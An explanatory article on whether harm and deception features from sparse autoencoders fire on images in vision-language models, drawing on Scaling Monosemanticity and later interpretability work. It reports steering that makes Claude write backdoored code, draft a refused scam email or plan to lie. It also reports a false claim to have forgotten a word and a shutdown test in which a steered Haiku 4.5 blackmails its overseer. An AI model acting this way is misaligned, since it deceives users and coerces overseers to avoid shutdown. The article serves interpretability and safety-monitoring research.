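# Harm and Deception Features That Fire on Images in Vision-Language Models

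## How images enter a language model and how features are read out

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. It computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the activations into features, each of which tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. A harm feature activates most strongly on inputs about weapons, violence, crime or other dangerous content, and a deception feature on inputs about lying, scams, concealment or manipulation.

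In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found harm and deception features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the safety-relevant features fired on pictures, although the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained only on text. A deception feature that fires on a picture does not show that the model is deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

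### From pixels to image tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, roughly one for each small square patch. A projector, usually a far smaller network, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's own word vectors. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the prompt as one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the path in a form close to this:

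V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

answer ~ f(answer | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E the encoder, P the projector, f the language model, q the text of the question and emb(q) its word vectors. The square brackets join the two lists end to end. Each vector in Z is an image token, which stands for part of the image. The language model handles it exactly as it handles a word vector.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected an image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. The encoder produces 256 vectors per picture, and a linear adapter (a projector with no hidden layer) maps each vector into Gemma's token space. The resulting 256 image tokens go directly after the marker that opens the sequence, followed by the user's text. Other models use more tokens. For example, cutting a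 picture 336 pixels wide into 14-pixel patches gives a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 tokens.

From there on, each position in the sequence has its own residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give the update at layer l for the token at position t:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

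The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term transforms what is already there. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that a mask stops attention from reaching later tokens. When the picture comes before the question, an image token can therefore carry information about the picture but not the question, while the last text token can draw on both. A feature that fires at an image token is then evidence about the picture, but one that fires at the end of the prompt may have been activated by the words.

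*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) names cross-attention modules as the main alternative to projection, in which text positions read the encoder's output through extra layers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one image token, and a mechanism called DeepStack that adds further features from several encoder layers to corresponding layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a variant of DeepStack in the Granite models. In a model that uses DeepStack, an SAE on an early layer may read an image token before all of its visual information has been added.

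### What the parts learn from

The encoder is usually pretrained. In Qwen2.5-VL, it first learns to match images to their captions through a CLIP-style objective, and then trains together with the projector and language model, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). LLaVA-1.5, an older and widely copied recipe, does not update the encoder. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reuses that recipe, training the projector alone on 558,000 image-text pairs and then the projector and language model on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. Lee and colleagues report that most current models update the encoder and language model together. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the projector alone on 300 billion tokens, the encoder and projector on 167 billion, and then all three parts on about 1.95 trillion over two stages.

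Both LLaVA stages have the same objective, which *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes as maximising the likelihood of the text output. The objective sets no direct target for the image tokens, so they take whatever form helps the model produce the right words. The same is true of native multimodal pre-training, the main exception to the usual approach. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it as training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text, with the loss computed only at text tokens. One such model, in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), has no pre-trained encoder and learns from 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens.

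So an image token for a dog may not resemble the text token "dog". Lee and colleagues trained a projector of 50 million parameters for GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion parameters, and changed nothing else. They then compared the average image token with the average text token by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. Despite the low similarity at the input, a simple linear classifier on the projector's output could already separate the object in a picture from its background with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this information was in different directions from those of text, it is uncertain whether a tool that has learned from text will work on pictures.

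### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE reads the model's activations at one place, often the residual stream of one layer, and tries to rebuild them from a few active features at a time. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer, where they expected abstract concepts. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

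Loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

In these equations, x is now the activation vector at one token. The encoder multiplies x by the weights wᵢ of feature i, adds a bias bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU). The result, fᵢ(x), is the feature's activation at that token, and the feature "fires" when this activation is above zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction dᵢ, then adds the products and a constant c to give the reconstruction x̂. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

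The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation to encourage sparsity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match, which would not make the activations any sparser. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so it is a useful but incomplete summary of the model's state.

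The same two quantities can be used to check how well a sparse autoencoder works on images. Venhoff and colleagues average the reconstruction error ‖v − SAE(v)‖² over all image tokens v at a layer, and they compute the share of the dictionary that is active on those tokens. If a dictionary reconstructs text well but image tokens badly, the features that fire on an image describe it poorly. This risk is greatest for a dictionary trained only on text. *Line of Sight* (2025) instead trains a dictionary on activations from a mix of image and text tokens.

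As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions instead of thousands, and a harm feature has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −0.5. Suppose also that its decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, that c is zero, and that no other feature is active.

| Invented token | Encoder sum | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
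| Text token (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 | 1.7 | (1.36, 1.02) | 0.41 |
| Image token (1.5, 0.5) | 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 |
| Image token (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.25 |

If the text token and the first image token both concern a pistol, for example, this is a shared feature, meaning that it fires on the same concept in text and in images. The zero in the last row may mean that the patch shows nothing dangerous, or that it shows part of a pistol that the model represents in a direction this feature misses. The activation alone is not enough to tell which. However, the error of 1.25 equals the whole squared length of the vector, which suggests that the dictionary has accounted for none of it.

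Steering uses the same SAE to change the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature to a chosen value, leave the error unchanged, and run the later layers on the altered vector. In the toy case, clamping the feature to 5 on the first image token raises its activation by 4, which adds 4 × (0.8, 0.6) to the vector and moves it from (1.5, 0.5) to (4.7, 2.9). In their experiments, they applied the change at every token position and typically had to clamp features outside the range seen in the SAE's training data to get interesting results. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

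### Firing, firing because of the harm, and having an effect

The weakest claim about a harm feature and an image is that the feature fires on that image. Running the image through the model and reading the feature's activation is enough to show this. Such examples do not show how often the feature fires on similar images or on other kinds of images. Templeton and colleagues chose their image examples by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, and state that these were not a random sample.

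Saying that the feature fires because of the harmful content is a stronger claim. A photograph of a man with a pistol also contains a man, a hand and particular lighting, and any of these might drive the activation. A matched control can test this, for instance the same photograph with a hairdryer in place of the pistol. Such controls are needed in practice. When Templeton and colleagues used pictures to search for features, they found a group that activated strongly on many images regardless of content. They discarded every feature that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, after which the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge. This works as a filter, but it is a much weaker control than a matched pair because a portrait differs from a bridge in almost every respect.

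Experiments also need to control for the prompt's wording. When Lee and colleagues removed the pictures from their benchmarks, GLM-5.2 still correctly answered 42.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning over images, compared with 56.8% with the pictures. Much of its apparent visual ability came from the wording of the questions. Similarly, a harm feature that fires late in a prompt that mentions weapons may be responding to the text rather than the image.

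A third claim is that the firing changes what the model does, and only an intervention can establish it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature might respond reliably to something and then play no further part in the computation. On two text prompts, they measured the effect of ablating each active feature, or setting it to zero. How strongly a feature fired had a correlation of only about 0.12 with that effect, compared with about 0.81 for attribution, a quick estimate based on gradients. Two prompts are a small sample, but the gap is large enough that a strong activation shouldn't be treated as proof of influence.

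Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum shows that its direction can change the output, but not whether the ordinary activation produced by an image does. Ablating the feature on that image tests this more directly. Similar interventions can work inside a vision encoder. *SAVERA* (2026) cites experiments by Pach and colleagues in which changing SAE features there affected the output of a multimodal language model.

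### Depicted harm, rendered text and altered pixels

Images can be harmful in different ways, and the kind of harm affects what a feature's firing would mean. Depicted harm is a dangerous object or act shown in the picture, such as a weapon or an assault. To fire on depicted harm, a feature has to respond to what things look like.

Rendered text is words that appear in a picture, and attacks that use it are called typographic attacks. The model has to read the words before it can recognise anything dangerous in them, and current models can read long passages. Lee and colleagues trained their projectors on 16,384 mathematics problems that reached the language model only as pictures, with a text prompt that was just a request for a solution. A feature that fires on a photographed page about explosives may therefore be responding to language that came in through the encoder, so its firing is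 weak evidence that it would also respond to a photograph of a bomb.

Optimised pixel perturbations are small changes that an attacker computes to push the model towards a chosen output. The picture may look innocent to a person and may contain nothing for a harm feature to respond to. Ordinary noise, by contrast, degrades a model's answers without steering them towards any particular one. In tests by Lee and colleagues, moderate noise made no clear difference to overall accuracy and severe noise lowered it by 21 percentage points. Neither result shows how the model would perform against a deliberate perturbation.

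### Refusal and the refusal direction

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests through further training on examples, which have largely been text. For example, Venhoff and colleagues used a finished Gemma chat model and kept it frozen while they trained the adapter, so any tendency it had to refuse came from its earlier training on text. Developers who train all the parts together can add harmful pictures to the refusal data, so the imbalance depends on how each model is trained and isn't fixed by the architecture. This imbalance is one possible explanation for why models fail to refuse harmful requests that involve images.

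To study refusal inside a model, researchers look for a refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which the model's tendency to refuse rises or falls. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a standard method to compute it. The method averages the last-token activations separately for 450 harmful and 450 harmless text prompts, then scales the difference between the two averages to length 1.

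r = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / ‖mean harmful − mean harmless‖

The formula contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, and a model usually refuses the first and accepts the second, so r could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in three text-only chat models. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. Steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. They then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer for a harmless request was "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer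 to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction affects whether the model declines more than whether it judges the request harmful.

When the same models accepted a harmful instruction, its representation at the end of the instruction was usually still closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it, even when the request is plain text.

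## Safety-relevant features that fire on images in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues describe image responses for two of the safety-relevant features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The unsafe-code feature fires on security vulnerabilities in code and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program or computer. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record what someone types) and jewellery with a hidden USB drive.

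Both features come from dictionaries trained only on text, yet they fire on relevant images. This suggests that Sonnet represents some abstract ideas similarly in text and images. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and the images described do not include weapons, violence or scam messages.

### How the researchers searched

The dictionaries were trained on text similar to part of Sonnet's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the format people use with the assistant. Their features still fire sensibly on both, which Templeton and colleagues see as a reason for optimism, though they call the observation very preliminary.

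Each feature's label gives its dictionary and its number, so the unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, belongs to the smallest of the three dictionaries and the backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, to the largest. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the smallest. That leaves about 12 million working features in the largest.

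The researchers usually searched for a feature by giving the model a prompt on some topic and looking at which features fired. For the unsafe-code feature, they instead fitted a linear classifier to the feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples, to find features that separate the two groups. Because they found this feature using code, its response to images of people bypassing security measures is harder to dismiss as the result of searching millions of features for one that happens to fire on a particular photograph.

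The team built a tool that finds pictures that strongly activate a given feature. It is useful for learning what a feature responds to, but not for measuring how many similar pictures leave the feature at zero, because those pictures never appear in its results.

To search in the other direction, from a picture to its features, the researchers used the negative-image filter, which discards features that also fire on an unrelated picture. In simplified notation, the filter keeps feature i only if

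fᵢ(picture of interest) > 0 and fᵢ(negative picture) = 0

For the picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature for the bridge itself ranked first. The next two features fire on text about places in San Francisco and on San Francisco phone numbers, and the fourth fires on descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

A photograph of a bridge is unlikely to contain a phone number, so the two San Francisco features probably fire because the bridge is associated with the city. A harm feature could also fire by association, for instance on a picture of a police station. The filter would not remove such a feature unless the negative picture happened to share the association. It can also remove useful features that fire only weakly on the negative picture.

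### From code to concealment

A hidden camera and a software backdoor both give someone secret access to information, though they look nothing alike. The unsafe-code feature has a similar link to its images, because a person who gets past a security barrier exploits a weakness much as an attacker exploits vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues observe that this feature responds both to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and to actual vulnerable code, and the images extend this pattern to another kind of input.

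This explanation is plausible, but the examples do not rule out simpler ones. The backdoor feature may respond to small electronic gadgets, or to the way shops photograph spy equipment. Advertisements usually contain words, so the response to keylogger advertisements may come from those words rather than from anything the picture depicts. Matched controls could separate these possibilities. If the feature fires on a necklace with a hidden USB drive but not on a plain necklace or an ordinary USB stick, concealment is the likely cause. If it fires just as strongly on the ordinary stick, it is probably responding to the hardware.

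Templeton and colleagues ran this kind of test in text for a code-error feature, 1M/1013764. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, so it detected more than typos. They report no such series of tests for images and describe no image response for this feature.

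### Hit rates and false alarms

Anyone using a feature as a detector would need to know what share of relevant pictures it fires on (its hit rate) and what share of irrelevant pictures it fires on (its false-alarm rate). Templeton and colleagues report neither rate for the unsafe-code feature or the backdoor feature.

The researchers did measure, for text, how often a feature's concept is present when the feature fires. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations of four harmless features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The features concern the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The strong activations all fitted the feature's name well, while the weaker ones fitted it less well. These features also fire on relevant pictures, but those activations were not scored. The researchers chose these four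 because they were easy to interpret, so harder concepts such as concealment may score worse.

Even in text, it was hard to measure how often a feature fires when its concept is present, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of writing about a concept. As a basic check, the team ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is encouraging, but it may not extend to hidden recording devices, which lack the fixed name and appearance of a famous landmark.

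*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique by a researcher who has also trained SAEs, argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Judging by eye from the published graph, the critique estimates that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are strong enough for the name to fit. The feature typically fires on text unrelated to the bridge. If developers shut a model down whenever its code-error feature fired, they would likewise get too many false alarms, and if they raised the threshold, they would miss real errors.

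One reply to the critique is that weak activations matter less, because removing them harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues similarly note that the largest activations affect behaviour most. This is a reasonable defence of the names as descriptions of what features do when they are strongly active. It is less useful for building a detector, which requires choosing an activation threshold, because a threshold that works on text may not work on images, which the SAE never saw in training.

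### Harm and deception features with evidence from text only

The evidence for the other harm and deception features in the paper comes from text. The table lists the main ones alongside the three code features. "None described" means that Templeton and colleagues don't describe an image response, not that they found the feature doesn't fire on images.

| Feature | Text that activates it | Image response | Effect on output |
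|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code (1M/570621) | Security vulnerabilities | People bypassing security measures | When clamped, the model writes code with memory errors |
| Backdoor (34M/1385669) | Discussion of backdoors | Hidden cameras and recorders, keylogger advertisements, jewellery hiding a USB drive | When clamped, the model writes a backdoor into code |
| Code error (1M/1013764) | Bugs and exceptions | None described | When clamped, the model treats correct code as faulty |
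| Scam email (34M/15460472) | Scam and spam emails | None described | When clamped, the model drafts a scam email it would normally refuse to write |
| Biological weapons (34M/25499719) | Discussion of the threat and development of such weapons | None described | None described |
| Secrecy (1M/268551) | Secret operations and discretion | None described | When clamped, the model plans to lie to the user |
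| Treacherous turns (34M/29589962) | People or companies that reveal their true aims once they have the advantage | None described | None described individually |
| General harm | Drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse | None described | Contributes most to a refusal, by a gradient estimate |

An appendix to the paper lists 35 features under the headings deception and social manipulation, dangerous or criminal behaviour, and weapons of mass destruction. They include features for bomb-making, chemical weapons, terrorist planning and people who trick others. Each feature has a short description, usually written by Claude. None of the descriptions mentions pictures.

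The appendix also lists features for spying on someone without their knowledge and for obtaining information through secret observation, both from the smallest dictionary. A photograph of a hidden camera seems at least as close to these ideas as to a software backdoor. If the backdoor feature fired on the photograph and the spying features did not, that would be evidence against the idea that meaning alone determines which images a feature fires on. Templeton and colleagues do not report this comparison.

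### Steering and the refusal test

The steering experiments used text prompts. The researchers clamped the unsafe-code and secrecy features to five times their observed maximum and the scam-email feature to ten times. At these settings the effects matched the features' names, so the backdoor feature, for example, can influence what the model writes about code. These experiments do not show whether a picture of a hidden camera activates that feature strongly enough to change an answer.

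For seven features, Templeton and colleagues compared steering the model with the SAE feature to steering it with a simpler direction. They built the simpler direction by subtracting the average activations on one or two contrasting examples from the average on one or two examples of the concept. It worked about as well as the feature in two cases, but in the other five, including secrecy, only the feature usefully changed the output. They caution that the comparison was not systematic and that the simpler method may do as well or better with more examples.

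The general harm feature is the most relevant to refusal. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a text request for instructions on making methamphetamine and looked at the point where the model was about to write "cannot". They then ranked the active features by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to that word:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) × (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation vector x changes the model's score for "cannot" relative to a baseline. A feature can fire strongly but have a low attribution if its direction has little effect on that score. With invented numbers, a feature with an activation of 10 and a g · dᵢ of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.1, while one with an activation of 2 and a g · dᵢ of 0.5 has an attribution of 1.

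One of the two prompts on which features' activation correlated only weakly with their effect was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer but ranked only 70th by activation. A search for the most active features on an image could similarly miss those with large effects on the model's output.

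The general harm feature had the highest attribution of any feature for the drug request. This is good evidence that a representation of harm contributes to Sonnet's refusals, but it comes from one prompt, and Templeton and colleagues do not report ablating the feature to see whether the refusal disappears. They also did not repeat the test with an image, so there is no direct evidence in the paper on whether recognising harm in a picture contributes to a refusal.

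### Content about deception and deception by the model

The texts that activate the deception features mostly concern people. Those that most strongly activate the treacherous turn feature include one about a company that breaks its promises once it dominates a market and one about a prosecutor who goes back on a deal after a confession. A model trained on many stories of betrayal needs some way to represent it, and Templeton and colleagues say that the existence of such features should not be surprising. Likewise, when the backdoor feature fires on a photograph of a hidden camera, the simplest explanation is that the model has recognised something about the object.

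The same feature can be involved in both recognising a kind of content and producing it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that the scam-email feature fires when Claude reads a scam email, and suggests that this helps the model recognise such emails and warn people about them. But artificially raising the feature's activation overcomes the model's training and makes it write a scam email. In ordinary use, a high activation on a picture of a scam message could therefore accompany a helpful warning. Anthropic likewise says that the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise means only that Claude could be sycophantic.

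The labels of features about dangerous AI can be misleading. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet ordinary questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, some of the features that fired concerned ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity. The researchers warn against reading this as a sign of malicious goals, since a feature about harmful AI may also fire when the model explains that it was trained to be harmless.

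They also studied a case in which Sonnet actually gave an untruthful answer. When they asked it to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, it claimed by default to have done so. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) was active just before the answer. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also worked. A monitor that watched only for texts or pictures about deceit might have missed this case, because the conflict feature's label does not mention lying.

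More recent work on production models supports the distinction between describing a behaviour and carrying it out. In *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary research notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compared features that look alike based on the text that activates them most. Two features in Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to concern desperation. The researchers tested them in a fictional scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Raising one feature made the model blackmail the person, but raising the other did not.

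To explain the difference, Goel and colleagues looked at which later features each one connects to. In their interpretation, the feature with no effect feeds into features about describing a willingness to act, and the other feeds into features about acting on it. They then tested this method on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that would change the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, where always placing the right one first would score 0 and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with only the top activating texts. Information about later features improved this to 0.381, and adding the output words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355.

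A score of 0.457 means that the strongest examples gave very little information about which feature drives the behaviour. The experiment used only text, but a picture that activates a feature is the same kind of evidence as a text that does. A collection of striking pictures for a deception feature would not show whether that feature plays a part when the model deceives.

### Whether dictionaries of different sizes agree

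The two image findings come from different dictionaries, and Templeton and colleagues do not report whether either has a counterpart in the others. A dictionary's features depend partly on its size. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An unsafe-code feature could split in the same way, and only some of the resulting features might fire on images.

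*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* informally checks how consistently safety-relevant features recur across dictionaries. It takes 22 such features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists for its smallest dictionary, looks for related ones in the list for the largest, and finds matches for only 7. It concludes that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, so whether a particular important feature turns up may depend on chance.

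The tally is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares short descriptions rather than features, and the matches depend on judgement. For instance, it counts no match for features about phishing and betrayal, although the larger dictionary has features for scam emails and treacherous turns. A commenter also doubts that the published list is exhaustive, and estimates an 80% chance that someone with full access to the dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing features.

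Templeton and colleagues provide firmer evidence that even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Sonnet can name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether it gets its own feature. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A dictionary trained on text may therefore lack features for things that are common in photographs but people seldom write about. The model may still represent such a thing, because several broader features can identify it in combination.

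### Drawings written as text, and later Claude models

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (*Circuits Updates*, October 2025) studied how newer Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, represent drawings written as text. They used ASCII art, which builds a picture out of keyboard characters, and SVG, a code format that describes a picture as shapes with positions and colours. They took the features from SAEs on a middle layer. The models received text rather than pixels, so no vision encoder was involved.

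Tarng and colleagues removed any comments that named the parts of a drawing, but an "eyes" feature in Haiku 3.5 still fired on the eyes of a face in both formats. It also fired on prose about eyes in several languages. An @ sign did not activate the feature on its own, but it did once the preceding lines had begun to form a head. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, which suggests that the feature responds to what the shape represents and not just to a particular character.

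The features also misfired. After the researchers rearranged the code for a drawing of a dog, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. In a human-drawn dog, no nose feature fired until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code. This sensitivity to order comes partly from the format, since the model reads SVG code from start to finish and cannot use later shapes to interpret earlier ones. Steering a "smile" feature downward in the Sonnet 4.5 base model turned a smile into a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate settings.

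These results support the idea that one feature can cover a concept across very different formats, and they include controlled changes, which the 2024 image examples lack. They are less informative about harm in photographs. The drawings were of faces, animals and a pelican on a bicycle, and Tarng and colleagues leave open whether features capture more abstract qualities. Code and ASCII art are also text, so the experiments do not test the hardest step, which is turning pixels into activations that a text-trained dictionary can decompose.

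Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable test of harm or deception features on images for a later production model, though it still uses SAEs in its safety assessments. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of its methods for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features include ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor", and the researchers use gradients to identify those that affect the output. The "rootkit/backdoor" feature has a label very similar to that of the backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, so it is an obvious candidate for repeating the hidden-camera test with matched controls.

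## Whether features learned from text carry over to image tokens

In Claude 3 Sonnet, some features learned from text also fired on pictures, but the evidence was a small set of hand-picked examples from a closed model. With open models, researchers can measure how well a text-trained dictionary handles image tokens in general. In some of these models, the dictionary works poorly on image tokens in the early layers and much better in later ones, but in at least one it works poorly throughout.

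An SAE only learns to reconstruct the kinds of activation in its training data, so when a text-trained harm feature stays at zero on a picture of a pistol, the SAE may be missing a harm representation that the model does have. An unfamiliar activation can also cause the opposite error by switching on many features at once, including some whose labels have nothing to do with the picture.

### Tracking image tokens through a frozen language model

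Venhoff and colleagues designed their model to test this question. They kept CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it frozen, so the linear map between them had to express images in a form that Gemma could already use, and existing SAEs for Gemma still applied. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text.

The resulting model is usable but weak. It scored 72.6% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, and 39.6% on GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes. LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was also trained on images, scored 87% and 62%.

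Venhoff and colleagues measured the reconstruction error and the share of active features at each of Gemma's 26 layers for 5,000 examples. As a baseline, they took the same measurements on a text-only version of every example, which gave the answer and then the question without the picture. In the early layers, the image tokens had a high error and activated an unusually large share of the dictionary's features. Both measures moved closer to the text values in deeper layers and converged with them around layer 18.

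A low error does not show that the active features have anything to do with the picture, so the researchers also tested the features' descriptions on 1,000 examples:

1. They removed every feature that fired on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text data behind the descriptions. Features that fire this often are usually hard to interpret.
2. At each layer, they took the three remaining features with the strongest activations on any image token.
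3. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched a concept in the picture.

The match rate rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers and levelled off around layer 18. The researchers left out the text positions of the image prompts, where the question's wording could activate the features.

The three measures agree, which is good evidence that Gemma's text features describe image tokens from about layer 18 onwards. But the match test is lenient, because one suitable description out of three is enough, and Venhoff and colleagues report no control that pairs the descriptions with the wrong picture. The filter would probably keep a narrow harm feature, such as one for pistols, but a general one that responds to drugs, slurs and violence might fire often enough in text to be removed.

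### Disagreement over late alignment

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with more models. They combined three language models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with three vision encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA). Unlike CLIP, the other two encoders learn from images alone. Both Gemma models showed the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues had found. In Llama, image tokens had a high error and activated too many features at every layer, and the rate of matching descriptions stayed low.

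Llama could still use the images. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it scored 76.6% on POPE, the same as the smaller Gemma model. A model can therefore answer questions about objects in an image even when a dictionary trained on text describes its image tokens poorly. If a harm feature did not fire in such a model, that would be very weak evidence that the model had missed the harm.

Kravets and colleagues conclude that Llama's activation space is harder for a projector to reach. But the comparison changes the SAEs along with the model. The Llama SAEs come from Llama Scope, a separate project from Gemma Scope, and they may work less well on unfamiliar inputs than Gemma Scope's, which could also explain the result.

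*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* adds a useful comparison, since it studies a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose language model continued to learn during training on images. The researchers started from the Llama Scope SAEs and trained them further on activations from 50,000 questions about pictures. They trained separate versions on the image tokens, the text tokens and the full sequence, and measured the fraction of variance that each left unexplained:

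FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

x̄ is the average activation, so an FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Mean FVU across layers was 0.005 for the text version and 0.037 for the image version. Image tokens were harder to reconstruct even for an SAE trained on them, though it still captured most of their variance. An SAE trained on images from random starting weights did worse, at 0.050, so starting from the text dictionary helped.

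The feature directions in the image version rotated far from the originals in the early layers but stayed close to them in the later ones. This looks more like the pattern in Gemma than the failure Kravets and colleagues found in Llama. The two studies differ in whether the language model was frozen and whether the SAEs were trained on image tokens, and either difference could explain the result.

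The answer also depends on the measure. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens directly with the model's word vectors. They retrieved the five nearest words to each image token by cosine similarity and checked whether any named an object in the picture. In several LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models, at least one token often matched the right object before the language model had processed anything, so by this measure some of the alignment is present from the start.

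However, only about 2% of the tokens covering a labelled object retrieved the object's name at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of image tokens are nearly the same for every picture. Removing the largest group of these, about 30% of all tokens, raised LLaVA-1.5's average score from 52.7 to 53.7. An average error over all image tokens can therefore hide the error on the few that matter. If the same holds for harm, a feature that fires on only 3 of a photograph's 576 tokens may still have detected a weapon.

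Fan and colleagues also offer a reason why early layers fit so badly. Image tokens enter the language model as much longer vectors than text tokens, and the early layers barely change them. In this respect they resemble activations from the middle of the model. When the researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 in which image tokens skipped the first layers and entered at layer 5, it scored 53.3 on average, slightly above the original. An early-layer SAE is trained on text at an early stage of processing, so it may reconstruct an image token badly even when the token already contains clear information about an object.

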